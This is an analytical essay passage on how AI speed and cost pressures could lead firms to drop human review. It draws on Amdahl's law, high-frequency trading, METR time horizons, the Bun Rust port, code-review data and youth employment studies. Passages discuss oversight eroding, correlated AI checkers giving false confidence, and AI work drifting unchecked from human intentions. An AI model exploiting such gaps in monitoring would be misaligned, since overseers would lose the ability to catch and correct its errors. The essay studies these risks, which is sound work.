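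Critch likes this argument because it doesn't depend on any particular story. When he describes one way AI could go wrong, listeners think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. The speed difference would matter whether a single AI system ran everything or millions of firms competed. He has also given a wider range for AI speed in the next decade, from 100 to a million times that of humans.

### From switching to thinking

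A thought takes many transistor switches, just as it takes many neuron firings. A language model has to write its tokens in order, because each one depends on those before it. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) estimates how long each token takes. AI chips tick about a billion times a second, but a matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 100 microseconds on a chip that is working efficiently. A large model might need 200 of them one after another for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives 50 tokens a second. In 20 milliseconds the chip ticks 20 million times and a fast neuron fires about twice.

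Erdil puts 50 tokens at about 20 words, whereas a fast typist writes about one word a second. The chip can also serve many users at once, but that doesn't speed up any single line of thought.

Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought, so AI systems no cleverer than people could still be much faster. But buyers will pay only for speed they can use. A hardware engineer replied to Erdil that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times as fast as a brain, though it would need some 300,000 times the area of a leading AI chip. Erdil doubted it could run that fast, partly because signals take time to cross so much silicon. Even the engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower, shared chips earn more from the same silicon and power.

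The leading models of 2026 still write at close to the rate Erdil calculated. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode at about 2.5 times that speed. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for the largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some other models are much faster, according to MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a June ranking that republishes another firm's measurements.

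| Writer | Tokens a second | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing quickly (Erdil's conversion) | about 2.5 | 67 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 3 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 76 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 222 | 45 seconds |
| Mercury 2 (Inception) | 1,075 | 9 seconds |

A buyer can't tell from these rates how soon a job will be finished. On its page *Claude Opus 5*, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis calls Opus 5 notably slow per task at its highest setting. The model wrote 128 million tokens in the company's standard tests, while the median was 65.4 million. A model that writes twice as much has to write twice as fast to finish in the same time.

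People are slow at reading as well as writing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that people doing all kinds of tasks make choices at only about 10 bits a second, where a bit is one yes-or-no distinction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that other researchers contest this figure, and puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, above which comprehension suffers. If English carries about one bit per letter and a token has four letters, a model writing 50 tokens a second produces 200 bits a second. A person could keep up with at most about a fifth of what one copy of the model writes.

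### Half a million lines in 11 days

A finished job is a better measure of the speed gap. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at the peak. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

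Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his estimate deserves some caution. But the translation is certainly in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concludes that the new Bun is running on millions of devices.

Finishing in eleven days instead of a year is about 33 times as fast, and most of that gain came from using many copies at once. Together the copies wrote 690 million tokens, which would have taken a single copy about 151 days at Opus 5's speed.

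The first stages went fastest. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from running took about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time was spent getting the program to pass Bun's existing tests. Some of these tests take more than a minute each, no matter how quickly the code was written. The computer running them also filled its disk and crashed several times.

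Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the original, but he relied mainly on the tests and on copies of Claude told to look for faults. Reading all of the million or so added lines at 500 lines an hour would have taken him about 2,000 hours, or a working year, and the speed advantage would have disappeared. The port introduced 19 known faults, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. Few jobs come with a working original to copy and more than a million automatic checks, so most work would probably speed up by less.

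### What speed does to the human step

Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour for a person to approve. Dropping the approval would shorten the job from ten hours to nine, which may not be worth the risk. If AI does the work 100 times as fast, the work takes 5.4 minutes, but the approval still takes an hour. Approval is now 92 per cent of the elapsed time, and dropping it would make the whole job 12 times as fast. The employer therefore has a much stronger reason to do without the reviewer, even though she is as quick and careful as before.

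Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If a fraction h of a job stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h at 0.1, the factor is 9.2 when s is 100 and can never exceed 10, however fast the AI becomes. A firm that keeps the approval gains very little if its AI goes from 100 times human speed to a million times, while a rival without the approval gets the full benefit. Company boards in Critch's production web stop meeting their AI managers for much the same reason.

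An hour's delay doesn't always make a firm lose business. A claims firm that wants to approve ten claims at once can hire ten reviewers, so it pays more in wages but the wait is no longer. The delay does most harm when each step has to wait for the one before. A product that goes through 20 rounds of design and approval would take about 22 hours with the reviewer and less than two without her. Since she goes home at night, those 22 hours would take nearly three working days.

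Firms can save much of this time without removing the reviewer. If she checks one job in ten, the average job takes 11.4 minutes instead of 65.4. A firm could also act first and reverse the decision if she objects, which works for a payment but not for a demolition. The firm still has to judge whether she catches enough errors to be worth keeping, though for some decisions the law requires a person anyway.

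### Work that sets its own pace

Many jobs include waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. Concrete has to harden, crops have to grow, and a customer may take a week to read an offer. Suppose the same job also needs a part that takes 90 hours to arrive. If the work is done 100 times as fast, the job takes just over 91 hours, and dropping the approval saves only about 1 per cent.

Readers of Critch's argument raised similar objections. A pilot that thinks 100 times as fast doesn't make a drone fly 100 times as fast. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so making the drone fly that fast would take at least 10,000 times as much energy. An AI system also has to wait for people when it needs them to do something. Another reader found this last point more worrying than reassuring, because a firm that could avoid relying on slow people would have an advantage over firms that couldn't.

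Two groups of writers disagree about how much such limits will slow AI. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the most consequential kinds of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responds to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, after which it would overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

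Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety already limits how quickly AI is developed and used. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in hours, whereas self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers could put them on real roads only gradually. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies won't let AI companies run as many as they like.

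The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals buy software slowly, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this has mostly happened without their institutions' involvement. It also argues that, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months, software that needs 20 years must be learning poorly from experience, and better software would need less of it. The group accepts that industry faces higher barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

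The example of the teenager is a good reply about how fast a system can learn, but a weaker one about how fast it can be proved safe. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles of driving. To be 95 per cent confident that a new system was at least as safe, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death, however quickly the system had learned. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year could cover that distance in six months. But all those cars would be on public roads before anyone knew whether they were safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to resist that.

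Better learning can also reduce the number of experiments without shortening each one. If a drug needs five two-year trials in a row and AI cuts the number of trials to two, development takes four years instead of ten, and faster thinking won't reduce it further. The AI Futures Project has the stronger case about office work such as processing insurance claims, where a firm can hand a task to software without building anything or running a trial.

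Physical delays affect staffed and autonomous firms alike, so they shrink the advantage of being fast. Suppose two companies each need 24 months to build a factory. If one plans it in a day and the other in a month, the faster company finishes only about 4 per cent sooner.

### Electronic trading

Share trading has almost no physical delays, and machines now do it far faster than people. An order is a short message, and a trade happens when an exchange's computer matches two orders. Suppose the price of a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago. A fund in New York that holds the same shares is now worth slightly more, but for an instant some traders still offer it at the old price. The trader whose order arrives first buys it at that price.

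Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the market. Their 2013 draft reports that prices which move together over periods a person would notice don't do so over the tiny intervals in which computers trade, and this keeps creating bargains. Competition doesn't remove these bargains. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median bargain stayed about as profitable. Firms therefore have to keep spending on speed to match their rivals. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

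Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish and colleagues want them to hold frequent batch auctions instead, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then filling them all at a single price. A firm that was 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news broke in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise its rivals would get their orders in too, and the best price would win. The slides for *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe this as moving competition from speed to price.

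Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would end the race between computers, but they wouldn't bring human traders back, because that interval is less than half of a typical person's reaction time. The 2013 draft suggested an interval of one second, which would give a person just enough time to press a button. Exchanges already hold auctions at the start and end of the day, and people can prepare orders for those in advance.

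Exchanges have little reason to adopt the proposal by themselves. They make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees, according to a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm, in its summary of a talk by Budish.

Budish later measured these races on the London Stock Exchange with Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill. In their 2022 paper, they found about one race a minute in the shares of a typical large company. The average race lasted 79 microseconds, and races made up about a fifth of trading. They cost investors about 0.0042 per cent of the value of all trades, or 42 cents on a $10,000 trade. At that rate, races would cost investors about $5 billion a year worldwide.

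The people who used to set prices by hand have mostly lost that role. Goldman Sachs had about 600 people trading shares in New York in 2000, and reportedly only two in 2017. But slow investors remain. A pension fund that holds shares for ten years doesn't need to beat other traders by microseconds. It loses a little money to faster traders when it buys and sells, but its members keep their claim on companies' profits.

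### Crashes and halts

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 showed how little time people may have to intervene. US regulators later found that a large investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points that day, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000.

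The fall in futures ended after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically halted trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed. Five seconds is far too short for people to investigate, but regulators have since strengthened the rules on longer halts. For most of the trading day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

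In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that batch auctions would probably make small crashes of this kind less likely too, because more orders would be waiting to trade at each moment. Trading fast can also ruin the firm that does it. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software.

### What would carry over to other markets

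People would probably lose their role in any market where the first to respond takes the whole prize, such as bidding for online advertising space or the last place on a cargo ship, because better judgement doesn't help someone who always responds too late. Firms in these markets may also waste money on speed, as traders did. But most business doesn't work this way. An insurer choosing a claims firm for the year compares prices and quality, so an offer that arrives a second earlier has no advantage.

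Slow people could also remain as owners and customers elsewhere if, like investors, they could pay a small fee for a fast machine to act for them. But investors are unusually well protected. Shares have public prices, so investors can check whether a broker has given them a fair deal. A company's owners have no such price for checking whether its management software still serves them. People also still write the trading programs, own the firms that use them and can switch them off. Human traders lost their jobs without people in general losing control of the market, whereas in Critch's production web people lose both their jobs and their control.

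Trading halts would be the hardest part to copy. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, and being unable to sell shares for 15 minutes does little harm. Autonomous firms that dealt directly with one another would have no exchange to stop them. Some might also run power stations or deliver insulin, and halting them long enough for people to understand a fault could do more damage than the fault.

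## Whether human checking stays worth its cost

A reviewer who holds up every job has to prevent enough losses to cover her wage and the cost of the delay. Whether she does depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and whether she can spot them.

### Which way the reliability gap runs

AI is most reliable at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, because developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward the right answers. It is weaker where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two trials by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of these tests useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI sometimes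 does better than people on matters of taste. Customers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred the AI's games to those of professional designers.

AI also seems to do better on small jobs than on large ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a comparison of people and AI agents at training a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's rough estimate, people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The best of six AI models was more cost-effective than people only on budgets below about $3,300. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

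A firm may still prefer software that makes more errors than a person if the software costs less overall. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to accept decisions of similar or even lower quality from AI agents if the agents save them enough money and effort. Suppose a claims handler costs $30 a claim and gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, and each error costs the firm $1,000. Including errors, her work costs $50 a claim. Software that costs $2 a claim to run and gets 4 per cent wrong would cost $42 a claim in total.

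### How errors compound

Long jobs give an agent many chances to fail. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a 100-step job. To raise that to 80 per cent, it would need a 99.78 per cent chance of success at each step.

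People also get more than one step in 1,000 wrong, but they finish long projects because they notice and fix most of their mistakes. If the agent could fix nine out of ten of its own errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37 to 90 per cent, and the longest task it could finish half the time would grow from 69 steps to 693. Actual AI progress seems to have come partly from better error correction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growing length of tasks that AI can do mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

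### What METR's time horizons measure

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. The 50 per cent figures get most of the attention and have grown very fast. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) is the source for the first four in the table, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, is the source for the fifth.

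| Model | Year | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure is less certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for both the work-week figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These measurements include longer and more open-ended tasks, so they may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

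A firm can't hand over a week's work to an AI agent just because the agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, since it would fail at half of such tasks. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, it would complete 87 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about 13 hours. An employer who wanted 99 per cent success would have to limit it to tasks of about 35 minutes.

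A model's time horizon can fall more steeply, as the required success rate rises, than a constant failure rate would predict. In late 2025 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. With a constant failure rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have been about an hour and a half. The model evidently failed at some short tasks that were hard for reasons other than their length.

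These estimates are also very imprecise. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its tests contained relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, which makes it hard to tell how much more a model could do.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which is a more serious problem for an employer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself has pointed out. A computer could score every task in the original set, no task involved other agents, and in very few did a single mistake have serious consequences. In real work, some mistakes do severe harm that an agent can't undo, such as paying a fraudster who then vanishes. Nearly all the tasks were in software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) stresses that AI's abilities vary greatly between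 kinds of work.

Companies' own records are closer to what an employer wants to know. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or a rescue, so the figure is weak evidence of how much labour the agents saved. But a firm that counted only successes would greatly underestimate how much help its agents needed. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is one commentator's reading of one company's data, but it fits the finding that AI does worse on work that nobody can mark automatically.

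### When a firm keeps the reviewer

Even a fairly unreliable agent may not be worth checking. The average loss that a check prevents is

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

Suppose the claims software gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, and each error costs the firm $1,000. Checking a claim then saves the firm $14 on average. If the reviewer costs $20 a claim, the firm saves money by dropping her.

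Now suppose each error also costs people outside the firm $5,000, perhaps because a family whose claim the software wrongly refused can't repair its house. The check is then worth $84 to society, over four times what it costs, but the firm still drops it because it has no financial reason to count this externality. If courts made the firm cover just 9 per cent of outsiders' losses, it would keep the check, which would save it slightly more than the $20 it costs.

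Better software makes this problem worse in one respect. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, each check saves the firm only $7, so even a $10 reviewer is no longer worth paying from the firm's point of view. Society would still gain $42 from each check.

Checking only some of the claims can save money as well as time. Suppose a program can pick out the riskiest tenth of claims, which contain half of all the errors. One in ten of those claims is wrong, so checking one saves the firm $70, well above the reviewer's $20 cost. Most of the reviewers would still lose their jobs, because the firm would need only a tenth as many.

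### Reviewers who make the result worse

The formula assumes that a reviewer never overrules a correct decision. Of every 100 claims in the example, the software gets 98 right and the reviewer fixes 1.4 of the two errors. If she also wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds nearly two new errors. The firm then has 2.56 errors per 100 claims instead of 2, and has to pay her as well. She reduces errors only if she overrules fewer than 1.4 per cent of the correct decisions. If the software's error rate fell to 0.5 per cent, that limit would fall to about 0.35 per cent.

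Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, AI alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent, but together they were right 69 per cent of the time. In another, people alone identified birds in pictures correctly 81 per cent of the time and AI alone 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Combining the two tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, probably because those people knew when to overrule it.

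Doctors had a similar difficulty. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it often failed to use the better answers available to them.

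These studies used AI systems that are now old, and most participants had no training in checking AI. Training might help. But if AI keeps improving, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task, where human involvement lowered the score, rather than the bird task.

A reviewer can also fail by agreeing too readily. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, discuss theoretical work by Susan Athey and others in which employees stop gathering information once an AI system usually makes the decision, because their effort rarely changes the outcome. They also describe an experiment by Ju and Aral in which workers paired with AI produced 50 per cent more and wrote better text, but their work became much more alike, which someone checking one piece at a time would have missed.

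### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking. In their model, a firm automates a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage, and this cost keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow. A person can check the result only if the cost of checking is within the firm's budget for it. That cost is

wage × time until the truth comes out / reviewer's experience

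Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. Checking a task costs $10 if the result becomes clear in an hour, but $1,600 if it takes 160 working hours. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce either figure. Comparing the two costs for each task gives four kinds of work, and the table adds an example of each.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
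|---|---|---|
| **AI does it for less** | Safe industrial zone (code with thorough automatic tests) | Runaway risk zone (long-term company strategy) |
| **People do it for less** | Human artisan zone (plumbing in an old house) | Pure tacit zone (building trust between rival companies) |

The danger lies in the runaway risk zone, because firms there have good reason to use AI without checking it. As AI gets cheaper, tasks move into the top row whether or not anyone can check them. Catalini and colleagues expect much of the unchecked work to look good by whatever measure the firm uses and to fail at what people wanted. They call the waste a "Trojan Horse" externality and measure it as

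(1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work

where alignment is a score from zero to one for how well the AI follows human intentions. If alignment is 0.9 and people check 60 per cent of 100 units of AI work, 4 units go to waste. If AI work then grows tenfold and people can check only 30 per cent of it, the waste rises to 70 units, though the AI is as well aligned as before.

Checking may also become more expensive. People learn to spot errors by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops training future reviewers. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience eventually becomes proportional to the time people spend doing such work or practising in simulations. Halving that time halves the stock and doubles the cost of each check. Experts can also be too expensive for the time they save. Someone with four times the experience finishes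 a check in a quarter of the time, but if she earns eight times as much, the check costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues disagree with Restrepo, who expects that people won't be missed in an AGI economy. They think people will still be needed to check AI's work and to accept liability when something goes wrong. Firms that could reliably check AI's work might sell insured results instead of software.

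The weakest part of the theory is its formula for the cost of checking, which multiplies the expert's wage by the time until the result is known. An expert who spends an afternoon checking a ten-year investment plan doesn't charge for ten years of work. Catalini and colleagues justify counting the full period by arguing that she remains liable throughout. But an insurer can spread that risk over thousands of decisions and would charge according to the likely loss. Checking could therefore be far cheaper than the model implies for decisions whose failures are rare and independent.

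The cost of checking can also change. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press summary of the research, describes the time a person takes to check work as fixed by biology. But the paper itself, by Catalini and colleagues, allows for tools that show reviewers what an AI system is doing, and for problems, such as mathematical proofs, whose answers are easy to check even when nobody understands how the AI found them. The paper doesn't measure either cost in real firms, so it explains why checking might become the bottleneck but not how often it does.

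### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

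The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month and found that AI accounted for only part of this increase, a rise of about 1.46-fold. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

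Reviewing didn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests accepted into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

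For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people didn't review less in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

He and colleagues describe the acceptance rate as essentially flat, although it fell six percentage points. The share of changes that undid earlier ones, a rough sign of mistakes, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after AI-written code went in.

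A manager could reasonably conclude that human review had been catching little that mattered, but the damage may not have appeared yet. These measures don't detect security holes, or code that works today but will be hard to change in three years. They also cover only the short term, so they are least useful for detecting the slow failures that Catalini and colleagues worry about most. The study found no sudden fall in quality at a company that was keen on AI and paid for as much of it as developers wanted.

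The company's spending on Claude Code also complicates the assumption that automated work costs almost nothing. It rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months, reaching roughly $19 per pull request. That is still little compared with an engineer's pay, so the company had no reason to slow down to its reviewers' speed.

Open-source software shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 AI organisations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage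 points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Among accounts the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

Code review also teaches people how the program works, a purpose that none of these figures measures. If people approve changes without reading them, they may keep the formal power to reject a change but lose the knowledge they need to use it. They would then lose influence even if every change were sound.

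### AI as the checker

The company in He and colleagues' paper replaced much of its human review with AI review. This works well if the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. In the claims example, an independent AI checker that caught 70 per cent of errors would cut the error rate from 2 to 0.6 per cent, a second would cut it to 0.18 per cent, and ten would leave almost no errors.

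Copies of the same model may share mistakes, like the shopping agents that Hadfield and Koh discuss. If half of the errors come from something every copy misunderstands, such as an unusual clause in the policy, one checker catches none of these and 70 per cent of the rest, leaving 1.3 per cent of claims wrong. Ten checkers still leave 1 per cent wrong, but the firm might feel much safer because all ten would agree. Catalini and colleagues warn of this kind of false confidence, where the share of work that appears to have been checked stays high while the AI drifts away from what people want. They assume in their model that shared errors are a serious problem, and don't estimate how common they are.

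Other research suggests that buying the checker from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

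Checking work against different information is more promising than getting another opinion on the same documents. Software that compares a claim with bank records or a photograph of the damage can find errors that rereading the form wouldn't reveal, and running a program tests it without relying on the judgment of the model that wrote it. A firm can also measure what its checkers miss by slipping claims with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, although it can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

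Even an imperfect AI checker is usually worth buying. One that costs $1 a claim and leaves 1.3 per cent of claims wrong saves the firm $7 a claim. But it also makes the human reviewer less valuable to the firm. If she catches 70 per cent of the remaining errors, her check saves $9.10 a claim instead of $14, so a firm that pays $10 for it would no longer keep her. No copy of the AI can detect most of the remaining errors. Catching them would be worth about $55 a claim if losses to outsiders are counted.

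## What jobs and firms show so far

A firm that needs fewer people will probably stop hiring before it lays anyone off. When a junior claims handler leaves, the firm can give her work to software instead of replacing her. So if competition is already pushing people out, the first signs should appear among people looking for their first job.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could take over.

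Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. There was no mass displacement, since employment rose 6 per cent across the whole sample and 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

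Firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely to quit or lose them than other young workers. The drop in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than as a helper.

The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this gap, but they test other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect.

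| Held constant | Shortfall (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three held constant, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, but this is hard to interpret because many exposed jobs are graduate jobs. The adjustment either accounts for something else that hurt young graduates or removes part of AI's own effect.

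### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work is a better explanation. It uses data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, so a study of AI alone may attribute the effect of remote work to AI. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

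The timing also supports them. Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Temple University (2026) reports that another economist, Joshua Mask, also found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations.

However, the remote-work row in the table uses Lambert and Schindler's own measure, and it barely reduces the gap. The gap in the payroll data has also kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025. Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. If so, no statistical method can cleanly separate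 the two effects.

Government payroll records show a similar decline. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but ten months later only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Few employers could have replaced workers with AI that quickly. Either something else caused the early drop, or employers hired less because of what they expected AI to do, which is the kind of reaction Jedlička describes.

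Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, look at unemployment instead. They use the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

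These results don't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, so the number of young people working in exposed occupations can fall without a rise in unemployment.

### More AI, but not clearly more profit

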